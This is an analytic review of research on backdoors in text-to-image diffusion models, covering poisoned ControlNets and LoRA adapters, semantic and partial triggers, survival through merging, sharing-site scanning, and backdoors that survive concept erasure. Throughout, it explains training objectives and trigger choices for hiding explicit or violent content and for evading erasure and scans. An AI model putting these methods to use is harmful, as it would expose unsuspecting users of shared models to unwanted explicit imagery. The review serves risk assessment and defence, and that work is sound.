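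A ControlNet is an add-on network that lets users guide an image generator with a picture as well as a prompt. For example, given an outline drawing that a program has extracted from a photo, it steers the denoiser at every step so that the new picture follows the outlines. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) reports more than 1,100 versions on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload another.

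Lapid and Dubin, who work at the company DeepKeep, planted a backdoor in this module, with explicit pictures as the target. An ordinary training example for a ControlNet pairs a photo with its outlines. To make a poisoned example, they put DeepKeep's logo on the photo, extracted the outlines again so that they included the logo, and replaced the photo with a fixed explicit image. Training then used the usual loss:

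$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_b(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The noise estimate is the sum of the base model's estimate, $\epsilon_b$, and the ControlNet's correction, $\epsilon_\phi$, where $c$ is the guide picture. The base model stays frozen, so only the correction can learn to associate the logo with the explicit image, and checking the base model's weights would not reveal this association.

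The researchers used 1,000 training images each from a collection of celebrity portraits and a collection of everyday objects. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of each set (roughly 10, 50 or 100 images) and tested each ControlNet on 100 new pictures with the logo added. An output counted as a success if a classifier rated it as probably unsafe and it closely resembled the attacker's image.

| Base model and type of image | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
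|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, objects | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, objects | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, portraits | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, portraits | 98% | 74% | 92% |

About ten poisoned images were enough for a success rate of at least 90% in three of the four settings. Adding more didn't reliably raise the rate. With 100 test pictures, chance could explain a difference of a few points but not the fall from 98% to 74%, so the results probably vary a lot between training runs. The attack clearly works, but the individual percentages are not very reliable.

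The ControlNet attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 2, even though that model's training data was filtered. This isn't a perfect test, because Stable Diffusion 2 can still draw some nudity. But the ControlNet trains on the explicit image itself, so the attack doesn't have to rely on what the base model learned. Filtering the base model's data is therefore probably a weaker defence against this attack than against EvilEdit.

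The prompts were bland templates that named a person or an object. The experiment didn't test whether a long, detailed prompt could override the backdoor. Turning the ControlNet's influence down below 40% of full strength almost eliminated explicit outputs.

The paper describes an attacker who controls a small part of the training data but takes no part in training. However, the researchers stopped training once the attack succeeded on all their validation images, which only someone running the training could do. The results are therefore better evidence about people who upload a malicious ControlNet than about people who slip a few images into someone else's dataset.

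The evidence that the backdoor stays hidden is weak. Lapid and Dubin say that pictures made without the logo are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model, but their quality table includes no unpoisoned ControlNet. In all four settings, pictures made without the logo had CLIP similarity scores 0.02 to 0.08 lower at 10% poison than at 1%. The paper also does not report how often the poisoned ControlNets produced an explicit picture from a guide without the logo, the figure that matters most to ordinary users.

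The experiment used only DeepKeep's logo as a trigger, and few people would guide a generator with a picture that carries it. If the trigger were a mark that appears on many pictures, people could activate it without typing anything unusual.

### Everyday scenes as triggers

Each of these triggers is a fixed word, character or mark. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) instead uses the meaning of a prompt as the trigger. One such trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor as well as any other wording.

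This is possible because prompts that mean the same thing have similar embeddings. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the embeddings became more similar after cross-attention turned them into values. The team trained the key and value matrices on 11 wordings of the scene, so that each produced the keys and values of the target prompt. A second term in the loss kept the model's response to fragments of the scene unchanged. The backdoor then worked for all 100 new wordings that GPT-5 wrote. FID improved slightly, from 24.49 to 23.83.

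The team tested five combinations of trigger and target on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. The triggers were all ordinary scenes, such as a dog chasing a ball in a park or a bird sitting on a branch. Three of the targets were harmless, including a pizza and an astronaut on a horse, and two were scenes with weapons. None were sexual. Both weapon scenes had a success rate of 100% on both models, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a hidden trigger can make an innocent prompt produce a disturbing picture.

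### Prompts that contain part of the trigger

A backdoor with an everyday trigger can also activate by accident. When Wang and colleagues made "beautiful cat" the trigger without further precautions, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could activate it. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion", prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch.

Both teams fixed this by preserving the model's response to the separate words during the attack, much as the clean picture of a dog limited the damage in the cat experiment. They showed the improvement with sample pictures but did not report how often accidental triggering occurred.

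Chen and colleagues did measure it. Without the term that protects fragments, 78% of incomplete prompts set off the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on XL. With it, the figures fell to 3% and 6%. A second test, which removed or changed parts of the scene, was less reassuring:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
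| No butterfly | 3.0% | 0% |
| No yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| A similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used pairs of common words as triggers so that ordinary users would type them. The triggers introduced biases, such as making a professor female. On Stable Diffusion XL, prompts with both "professor" and "cinematic" showed a woman 68.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the unaltered model. Prompts with only one of the two words still showed a woman 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 15.3%, although the training set included clean examples of each word alone. For another pair, "president" and "writing", the bias appeared in 64.6% of pictures with both words but only 9.8% with one.

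Whether typing only part of a trigger activates the backdoor depends heavily on the words and the model. Both attackers and people estimating the risk would have to test this for each trigger.

### Changes without any trigger

Prompts that resemble a backdoor's trigger can set it off by accident. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that a backdoor can also change the pictures produced from prompts that resemble its target. They planted a Rickrolling backdoor that turned pictures black and white when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then produced a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat", a prompt without the trigger.

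They measured how far the backdoor had moved each prompt's embedding:

$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the encoder before and after the attack. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for 120 prompts that asked for black and white as for 120 neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog. The ratios are high partly because the drift for neutral prompts was very small.

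Chen and Zhu attribute this to two competing terms in the loss. One pulls varied triggered prompts towards the target, while the other penalizes moving ordinary prompts from where they were. Most of the resulting distortion is around the target. Earlier tests didn't detect it because they averaged over everyday captions, very few of which specify a black-and-white photo.

With the black-and-white backdoor, the drift made pictures match style prompts significantly less well than before. With the dog backdoor, related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly overall ($p = 0.83$), though the worst-affected dog prompts lost some accuracy.

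A backdoor in the encoder can therefore affect pictures even when the trigger is absent. Without its trigger, the black-and-white backdoor made the model worse at producing black-and-white pictures but had little effect on neutral prompts. By analogy, a backdoor with an explicit target might mainly distort requests for explicit pictures, and perhaps related ones, such as prompts about swimwear. This result gives little reason to expect explicit pictures from a prompt for a landscape. The analogy is a guess, because Chen and Zhu tested only harmless targets.

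The effect on other prompts also depends on the method of attack. Chen and Zhu found very little effect when the attacker trained only the encoder's embedding of a new trigger word. They did not test backdoors in the denoiser.

### How often would ordinary users meet a trigger?

Researchers often say that a backdoored model is safe on benign prompts, meaning prompts without the trigger. A user would probably call any prompt benign if it asks for something harmless, even if it contains a trigger like "beautiful cat".

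Suppose a service receives $N$ prompts a day. A share $f$ contains the full trigger, which works at a rate $s$, and a share $g$ contains only part of it, which sets off the backdoor by accident at a rate $r$. The expected number of unwanted pictures is then

$$N(fs + gr)$$

The table uses invented numbers for a service with 10 million prompts a day. To keep it simple, the full trigger always works.

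| Trigger | Prompts with full trigger | Prompts with part of it | Accidental rate | Unwanted pictures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letter in an English word | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Cat chasing a butterfly in a yard | 10 | 200 | 10% | 30 |
| "Beautiful cat" | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1% | 3,000 |

In the last row, two-thirds of the unwanted pictures go to people who never typed the full trigger. When the trigger is a phrase made of common words, even a low rate of accidental activation can matter more than the success rate most papers emphasise.

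3,000 unwanted pictures a day would attract attention quickly, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to choose a rare trigger. *FameBias* (2024), for instance, avoided trigger words that are common in text, to keep the attack specific and the model useful.

A rare trigger can still reach ordinary users if someone else puts it in their prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this with a malicious tool for improving prompts, or by posting prompts online for people to copy. Someone who pastes "a photo of a dog" with an invisible character in it cannot see the difference. The attacker would need to control both the model and the source of the prompt, which is considerably harder than just uploading a model.

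## Shared checkpoints, adapters and model merges

A backdoor in a base model reaches only the people who download that model. A backdoor in an adapter can reach more people, because the file is small and people load several at once. Many also publish new models made by merging adapters and checkpoints. How far a backdoor could spread this way depends on whether it survives merging and whether the sharing sites would detect it.

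### What people share openly

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied Civitai, which had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. They collected 4,847 "bounties" from October 2023 to January 2025, posts in which a user offers payment for a model, an adapter or a picture. In 43% of them, at least one example image had a Civitai rating of R or higher, and the share rose over time. R is a broad category that includes partial nudity and graphic violence. OpenAI's moderation tool was more lenient and flagged something in 31% of the bounties that had images. In 323 bounties, some of them also explicit, users requested deepfakes, meaning realistic pictures of identifiable people.

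*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly LoRA adapters on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Many had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, which the sites' terms prohibited at the time. Ghosh and colleagues report that an earlier study of 87,000 Civitai models, by Wei and colleagues, found that people who make abusive content often become more prominent on the site.

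All of these models are openly labeled with what they do. They can greatly harm the people they depict, but the person who downloads them knows what to expect. Hawkins and colleagues identified deepfake models by their names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures. An adapter that hides its explicit content behind a harmless description would look like any other adapter in such data, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common hidden backdoors are.

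The most-downloaded Civitai checkpoints mostly drew nude women when the prompt was just "woman", although nobody had planted a backdoor in them. Merging can also cause this by accident. If somebody merges an openly explicit adapter into a general-purpose checkpoint and doesn't mention it, the next user may get explicit pictures from ordinary prompts. With so many explicit adapters in circulation, this is probably more common than deliberate backdoors, but none of these studies measured how common either problem is.

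### "Cool car" and "high-quality"

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, tried to hide a backdoor in an adapter that otherwise draws cars well. They wanted "car" to produce a car and "cool car" to produce a cat, a dog or a plane. With ordinary training on a mixture of correct and mislabelled pairs, the attacker's object appeared in only 5.4% of pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% with XL.

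The two phrases have similar embeddings, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and an adapter has to treat them very differently. In a single layer, the difference between its effects on them is limited by

$$\lVert BA\,c_1 - BA\,c_2 \rVert \le \lVert BA \rVert\,\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert$$

If the embeddings of "car" and "cool car" are close together, $BA$ must be large in the direction that separates them. Training on the correct pairs pushes "car" one way and training on the mislabelled pairs pushes "cool car" the other way, but most of each update affects both phrases.

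Lyu and colleagues blame the adapter's low rank. That is probably not the whole explanation, because EvilEdit succeeded every time with a zebra as the target, even though the change it computes for a single embedding has a rank of only one. A low-rank change can evidently separate similar phrases, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find one that does.

Their attack, MasqLoRA, gives the training a more direct goal. Let $T$ be the original text encoder and $T'$ the encoder with the adapter loaded. Besides the usual denoising loss, MasqLoRA trains the adapter so that

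$$T'(\text{trigger}) \approx T(\text{target})$$

The trigger becomes another name for the target, which the base model can already draw. Success rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on XL. When the team gave this goal too much weight, "car" without the trigger also started to produce cats. The main test used only the prompts "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a cool car", so it's unclear how the adapter would affect other uses of "cool", such as "a cool jacket".

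The team then hid six categories of disturbing content (nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm) in adapters for six artistic styles, such as oil painting and pixel art. Success rates ranged from 75% to 88% and averaged 81%, and no category was clearly harder than the others.

The trigger was "high-quality", a phrase that people might well add to a prompt to get a better picture. The result is unusually relevant to ordinary users because they could set off the backdoor without the attacker's help. But the test prompts contained only "a picture", the trigger and the name of the style. A real prompt would usually also name a subject, such as a village by a lake, which might weaken the effect. The paper also gives no rate of disturbing pictures for prompts without the trigger. An adapter like this would probably attract complaints quickly.

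*Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents PoisonLoRA, an attack whose adapters hide explicit or violent content behind a secret key that ordinary users would never type. With the key, the success rate was 85–99% for explicit content and 90–100% for violent content. Ordinary training on poisoned data had a success rate of about 1% or less.

The rate at which explicit content appears by accident matters more for users without the key. When prompts contained only the words that activate the adapter's advertised style, explicit content appeared up to 6 percentage points more often than with a clean adapter. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so 6 points could be three pictures. The paper describes the increase as nearly zero, but if it is real, it would affect many users of a popular adapter.

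Both teams needed the adapter to keep working normally without the trigger, so the failure of ordinary training doesn't mean that adapters are hard to corrupt in general. An attacker who doesn't mind if every picture of a car is wrong doesn't have to meet that requirement, and could train an adapter much as Wu and colleagues trained their cat model.

### Turning an adapter down

Users can choose an adapter's strength, $a$, typically between 0 and 1. The weights become

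$$W' = W + aBA$$

For an input $h$, the layer's output is $Wh + aBAh$, so halving $a$ halves what the adapter contributes there. The finished picture needn't change in proportion, because the effect passes through many layers and denoising steps. Chen and colleagues measured how often the hidden content appeared at different strengths:

| Strength | Explicit content, four adapters | Violent content, five adapters |
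|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2–24% | 8–30% |
| 0.6 | 18–64% | 30–50% |
| 0.7 | 48–84% | 56–72% |
| 0.8 | 66–88% | 76–88% |
| 0.9 | 72–96% | 90–96% |
| 1.0 | 80–98% | 94–100% |

On average, halving the adapter's strength cut the success rate for explicit content from about 90% to 10%. Raising the strength doesn't always help the attacker. At a strength of 1.5, three of the five adapters for violent content produced it 36% of the time or less, probably because such a large change damaged the pictures.

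These numbers don't give a safe setting, because whoever makes the file decides how large $BA$ is. A setting of 0.5 for one adapter may be as strong as 1.0 for another.

### Adding and averaging

People use "merging" for two operations that affect a backdoor very differently. Loading several adapters together, often called stacking, adds their changes:

$$W' = W + a_1B_1A_1 + a_2B_2A_2 + \dots$$

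A poisoned adapter keeps its full strength here, although the others may interfere with it. Averaging whole models dilutes it. Suppose somebody merges a poisoned adapter into a checkpoint at strength $a$, then averages that checkpoint with $k-1$ clean ones built on the same base model. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between clean model $i$ and the base, the result is

$$\bar{W} = W + \frac{a}{k}BA + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\Delta_i$$

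With $a = 0.8$, averaging with one clean model leaves the backdoor at a strength of 0.4, and averaging with three leaves it at 0.2. Each 50:50 merge with a clean model halves the backdoor's strength, so five in a row leave 1/32 of the original. The table suggests that one or two such merges would remove most of the effect, unless the attacker had made the change unusually large.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) points out that a weighted sum of adapter weights gives the same result in each layer as the same weighted sum of the adapters' outputs, so it makes no difference whether the user combines the weights in advance or lets the program add up the outputs.

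Averaging the two thin matrices separately does make a difference. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this shortcut for some adapters for FLUX.2, a recent transformer model. For a poisoned adapter $B_1A_1$ and a clean one $B_2A_2$, it gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

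The poisoned product keeps a quarter of its original strength, compared with half in a true average. The two mixed terms belong to neither adapter, and their effect on a backdoor is hard to predict.

### Do backdoors survive in practice?

Chen and colleagues merged an adapter containing hidden explicit content with a clean one. The key still unlocked the hidden content 80.4% of the time when the adapters were merged at a ratio of 1:1, and 46.4% of the time at 1:1.5 in favour of the clean adapter. Without the key, explicit content appeared 4 to 10 percentage points more often than normal, so the merge may have made accidental explicit output slightly more likely.

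The 80.4% success rate seems to come from adding the adapters rather than averaging them. A true 1:1 average should give roughly 8%, the poisoned adapter's success rate when used alone at half strength.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most alarming result, that a backdoor kept working 100% of the time through five successive merges. The tests on Civitai used brand logos and scam links, not explicit or violent pictures. In a separate test, the scam links never appeared at strengths of 0.5 or 0.6, so they should have vanished if each merge had halved the strength. The result is therefore decent evidence that a backdoor survives when people keep adding adapters, but not that it survives repeated averaging.

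MasqLoRA also worked fairly well when several adapters were loaded together. With four adapters, its success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. However, all four were MasqLoRA adapters, so the test doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive among clean ones. The pictures for ordinary prompts also got worse, with CLIP scores falling from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. Users might well notice that and remove some of the adapters.

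In the most direct test of averaging, *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of small diffusion models 50:50. These models generate pictures without a text prompt, and the backdoor makes them produce one fixed image when the input contains a trigger. In seven of the 14 cases, only one model had a backdoor, and in the other seven, both did.

| Attack | Cases | Success after averaging |
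|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, designed to survive merging | 4 | 100%, 100%, 48% and 0% |
| Three other attacks | 10 | 0% in nine cases, 0.2% in one |

Averaging therefore removed nearly all the backdoors that were not designed to survive it. The BadMerging results are less worrying than their success rates suggest, because in the two cases with 100% success, the merged model's FID on ordinary pictures was about 430, compared with less than 50 for the other attacks on the same dataset. Those models were badly broken even without the trigger, so hardly anyone would keep using them. Only the 48% case combined a surviving backdoor with normal picture quality for its dataset.

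Zhang and colleagues also ran models in pairs and combined their outputs at each step, varying how much influence each model had from step to step. At least one backdoor survived in all seven cases where both models had one, with success rates of 54–100%, but none survived in the seven cases where one model was clean. Adding a clean model seems to help a lot, at least against these attacks. None of these experiments used text prompts or unsafe pictures, so a similar test with full Stable Diffusion checkpoints would be very useful.

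Backdoor results for classifiers may not apply to image generators. *BadMerging* (2024) originally attacked merged CLIP models that sort images into categories, and *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) studies backdoors in the same kind of merge. A backdoor works in a classifier if the wrong label scores even slightly higher than the right one, whereas a generator has to build the attacker's whole picture over many steps. A weakened backdoor could plausibly still work in a classifier but fail in a generator.

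### What the sharing sites check

Most automatic scans look for malicious code. Many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code on the user's computer as soon as a program loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists the code libraries each pickle file calls on, so that users can spot suspicious ones. It also describes safetensors, an alternative format for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository and warns users about unsafe files.

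Other scanners do similar work. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a tool that runs the antivirus program ClamAV on a model file. Arc en Ciel, a smaller sharing site, checks each file's format and allows normal downloads only after a clean scan. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security company JFrog that looks for "malicious behavior" in models, meaning code inside the files rather than the pictures the models produce. A sample report in Protect AI's *ScanMe / Models* has a heading for backdoor threats, but the threats it lists all involve running code.

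These scans are useful against malicious files and extensions, but they can't find a backdoor like MasqLoRA, because its hidden behaviour is in the weights and a valid safetensors file can contain it.

Sites also moderate what people can see, including the sample images on Civitai, which are rated from PG to XXX. At the time of the 2025 deepfake study, Civitai allowed a lot of sexual content but prohibited sexual depictions of identifiable people. Moderators can enforce such a rule, however imperfectly, when a model's name and pictures reveal what it is for, but an attacker can upload innocent samples for a model with a hidden backdoor.

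Chen and colleagues tested the checks on two sharing sites, Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib, by uploading poisoned adapters. All passed and worked in the sites' own online generators. The team set the uploads to private, deleted them afterwards, and used only the logos and scam links, because explicit tests would have broken the rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the sites would have caught explicit pictures as users generated them, or how long a public upload would have lasted once people could report it. Both sites acknowledged the team's warning but described no plans to fix the problem.

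According to the team, both sites also compare file hashes, mainly to stop people from reposting other users' models. A site could use the same method to block a known poisoned file. But any merge changes the weights and therefore the cryptographic hash, so the site wouldn't recognise a merged copy even if the backdoor still worked.

None of the scans described here loads a model, gives it a range of prompts and checks the pictures. Even a simple test of this kind would probably catch an adapter that responds to "high-quality", an obvious phrase to try. It would almost certainly miss a secret key, but ordinary users are very unlikely to type one.

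## Backdoors that survive concept erasure

In experiments presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Braun and colleagues found that hidden triggers often still work after concept erasure. If somebody erases nudity from a downloaded checkpoint, a trigger may still make the model produce it. Erasure is therefore an unreliable precaution for a model of uncertain origin.

An attacker links a trigger to nudity in a model that can draw it, then publishes the model. A well-meaning third party downloads the model, erases nudity, confirms that requests for nudity no longer work, and passes the model on as safe. Anyone who types the trigger can still get the erased content. The team calls this an erasure evasion backdoor. The attacker has to guess which concept somebody will later erase, but nudity is a likely choice.

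### Four places to make the link

The team tested four attacks, which intervene at different points between the training data and the finished picture.

The data attack needs no access to the model. The attacker publishes pictures of the concept with captions that contain the trigger, and a developer who trains on them unknowingly links the two.

The other three attacks change weights. One adapts Rickrolling, which makes the link in the text encoder, and another adapts EvilEdit, which makes it in the cross-attention matrices.

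The deepest attack is the team's own, and it spreads a low-rank change across all the layers of the denoiser. It minimises

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon^*(z_t,t,c_{\text{ta}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{tr}}) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $c_{\text{ta}}$ is the target concept and $c_{\text{tr}}$ is the trigger. A frozen copy of the original model, $\epsilon^*$, predicts the noise for the concept, and the working copy, $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to make the same prediction for the trigger. Further terms preserve the model's other responses.

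Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *GEM* that many concept erasure methods train a model to respond to an unsafe prompt as the original model would to a safe one. The attack reverses this by training the model to respond to a harmless-looking prompt as the original would to an unsafe one.

### Why erasure misses the link

Erasure methods start from the name of the concept, and the defender doesn't know the trigger. Changing the model's response to one word probably affects mostly words with similar embeddings, as in the cat experiment. An attack on the text encoder makes the embeddings of the trigger and the concept nearly identical, so erasing the concept also erases the trigger. In the tests with celebrities, this backdoor worked about 90% of the time before erasure and almost never after UCE.

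An attack on the denoiser leaves the trigger with its own embedding. If that embedding has little in common with the concept's, erasure barely affects the trigger. UCE is the clearest case, because its objective has terms for the concepts to erase and preserve, but none for an unknown trigger. The cross-attention backdoor still produced the erased celebrity in 69% of pictures after UCE, compared with 74% before.

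The backdoor also benefits because erasure can leave a model able to draw the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between steering a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to draw it. They tested erased models without backdoors by having the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the first 10 of 50 steps and an erased model finish the picture. A classifier recognised the erased object in 62% of the pictures finished by the UCE model and 55% of those finished by the ESD-x model, compared with 78% for the unedited model.

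A half-finished picture already contains part of the concept, so these rates don't measure how much the erased models could draw unaided. But they suggest that UCE and ESD mostly block the usual way of reaching a concept. An attacker who has prepared another way doesn't need to teach the model to draw the concept again.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that, even without an attacker, a prompt that looks safe in an initial test may still reproduce the erased concept when generation starts from different random noise.

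### Methods that search for other routes

Researchers knew before this study that unusual prompts could bring back erased concepts, and they had developed more robust erasure methods in response. Braun and colleagues tested three of these methods.

RECE starts with a UCE edit. It then calculates which embedding would now come closest to reproducing the concept's old keys and values, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process.

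RECELER searches by gradient descent, using the denoiser's noise predictions. It looks for the embedding

$$c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon^*(z_t,t,c_{\text{ta}}) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

which makes the partly erased model behave most like the original model drawing the concept. It then trains small add-on modules to suppress the result, mainly where the concept attracts a lot of attention. AdvUnlearn applies a similar search but changes the text encoder, and it trains on a selection of ordinary prompts to protect the model's other abilities.

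Such a search could in principle find the trigger, but many different embeddings may bring a concept back, and each round removes only what it has found. *VisualErase* (2026) makes a related criticism of RECE and AdvUnlearn, that they build their robustness around prompts or embeddings associated with the erased concept. A good backdoor trigger has no such association until the attacker creates one.

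The searches do help. RECE completely removed the cross-attention backdoor that had survived UCE in the celebrity tests, but the deepest backdoor still worked 80% of the time. Against RECELER, training that backdoor for longer helped the attacker at first, then made it less likely to survive. The team suspects that RECELER's search finds a stronger link more easily, which would mean the attacker faces a trade-off too, at least against this method.

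### How much explicit content came back

For the explicit-content test, the team erased nudity and related concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated pictures from 931 prompts, adding the trigger to each prompt for the poisoned models. The team then used NudeNet to count exposed body parts.

| Erasure method | No attack | Data poisoning | Deepest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 819 |
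| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 38 |
| UCE, ESD, MACE and RECELER, average | about 90 | about 150 | about 540 |
| All six, average | 72 | 156 | 503 |

The deepest attack increased the average count of detected body parts sevenfold. RECE did worst, with a sixteenfold increase, although its purpose is to find routes that UCE misses.

The average for data poisoning depends heavily on RECE, whose count rises sixfold. The count for the other five methods rises only from about 76 to 120.

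Data poisoning sometimes made erasure work better. With AdvUnlearn, the count fell from 18 to 2. This may be because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so the trigger no longer reaches the denoiser in the form it was trained on. The trigger would then be a few irrelevant words in the prompt. This explanation fits the celebrity tests, where the data backdoor also failed against AdvUnlearn but the text-encoder backdoor remained a threat.

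After the team erased a celebrity, the deepest backdoor still produced a recognisable likeness in up to 82.5% of pictures, and data poisoning did so in up to 80.2%. For erased objects, the deepest backdoor succeeded 71.6% of the time on average and 94.4% at most, while data poisoning succeeded up to 92.7% of the time.

The choice of trigger makes a big difference for explicit content. An earlier version of the paper includes results for a nonsense string that had worked well for celebrities. With that trigger and the deepest attack, MACE and RECELER produced 38 and 28 detections, fewer than the 45 that each produced with no attack. The team preferred an invented person's name, which worked better. A name may also raise the count slightly without any backdoor, because it can put a person in the picture. The results in the table therefore come from a well-chosen trigger, and an arbitrary one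 might do much less.

### Were the prompts innocent?

Most of the 931 prompts are not innocent. They are the sexual category of I2P, a test set that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The researchers collected 4,703 real users' prompts by searching for keywords such as "nudity". Some of the prompts mention nothing unsafe, but many are explicit requests. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) reports that the safeguards of popular image generators blocked all but about 1,100 of the 4,703 prompts. They blocked sexual prompts almost four times as often as hateful ones.

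The explicit-content test shows that a trigger can undo erasure for people who are mostly asking for sexual pictures already, but not that it can turn a request for a landscape into pornography. The team's illustration, in which "tree" triggers nudity, describes a possible attack that the team did not measure.

The celebrity tests are closer to the case of innocent prompts, because the team replaced the celebrity's name with the trigger in phrases like "a portrait of", so nothing else in the prompt referred to that person. The same approach might well work for nudity, since the deepest attack also used neutral phrases in training. This would be easy to test by erasing nudity from a poisoned model and comparing its outputs for a few hundred everyday prompts with and without the trigger.

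Prompts without the trigger are worth checking too, because in the earlier version the deepest attack raised UCE's count from 108 to 182 detections even when the trigger was absent. Those detections came from the same sexual prompts, so ordinary users might see no change. The team also reports that its first attempts shifted the whole model towards harmful pictures, so it weakened the training. But an attacker who doesn't care about hiding has no reason to weaken the attack, and such leakage could affect people who never type a trigger.

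The backdoor is useful to an attacker when somebody else runs the erased model, for example as a public service. Attackers don't need it for their own use, because anyone who can poison Stable Diffusion already has a model that draws nudity. With a public service, the attacker could use the trigger to get forbidden pictures, or could embarrass the owner by choosing a trigger that customers will type. The tests are much better evidence for the first possibility than for the second.

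### How realistic is the data attack?

The data attack would be the most worrying of the four if it worked under realistic conditions, because the attacker only has to publish pictures and captions. Braun and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 100,000 steps, with 1% of the samples poisoned. Each step used one image, so the model trained on a poisoned example about 1,000 times.

An outsider could not realistically poison 1% of a web-scale dataset. Schramowski and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's main training set at 2.32 billion image-text pairs, and 1% of that is 23 million. But for a rare trigger, the number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share, as it did in the language models that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker could realistically publish a thousand pictures.

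A thousand may not be enough in pretraining. When each step uses a single image, a poisoned pair determines the entire update. Pretraining averages each update over many images, so the same pair has much less influence. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a link that survives erasure, but not how many pictures an outsider would need to create one in a model trained from scratch.

Explicit pictures also have to get past the developer's image filters, and a captioning model may replace a caption that contains the trigger. A developer who filters thoroughly has less need to erase nudity later. The attack is therefore most plausible against a developer who fine-tunes on poorly filtered web images, keeps the original captions, and relies on erasure to remove nudity afterwards.

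The deepest attack doesn't face these obstacles, because the attacker only has to fine-tune a model and get somebody to download it.

### What RECELER's resistance costs

RECELER was the most resistant of the five methods in the earlier version's celebrity tests. The deepest backdoor produced the erased person in 19% of pictures after RECELER, compared with 49% after MACE and 82% after UCE. But RECELER also made the model worse at depicting other celebrities. A classifier recognised them in 67% of pictures, compared with 92% for the original model and 91% after UCE.

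Concept erasure can make a model noticeably worse and still give little protection from this attack. RECE reduced recognition of other celebrities to 71%, almost as low as with RECELER, but the deepest backdoor still worked 80% of the time.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to RECELER. The team gave RECE a list of 1,000 celebrities to preserve, whereas RECELER has no such list and relies on limiting its changes to relevant parts of the image. The recognition scores also provide little evidence about landscapes or furniture, and losing celebrity likenesses might not matter to a company that only wants to prevent nudity.

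The team ran RECELER for only a tenth of the recommended number of steps to limit the damage. Partway through, the celebrity's name no longer produced the picture at all, but the backdoor still worked about half the time, so a defender who tests only the name would probably stop too soon. Further training suppressed the backdoor considerably, but recognition of other celebrities fell below 80%.

Independent experiments have found a similar trade-off without backdoors. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues searched for embeddings that would bring back erased objects and art styles. They succeeded 71% of the time against UCE but only 6% against STEREO, another robust method. A classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75% after UCE and 53% after STEREO. Amara and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More than Intended?*, also found that erasure can suppress related concepts and distort pictures of them.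 RECELER's losses are therefore unlikely to be specific to the celebrity tests.

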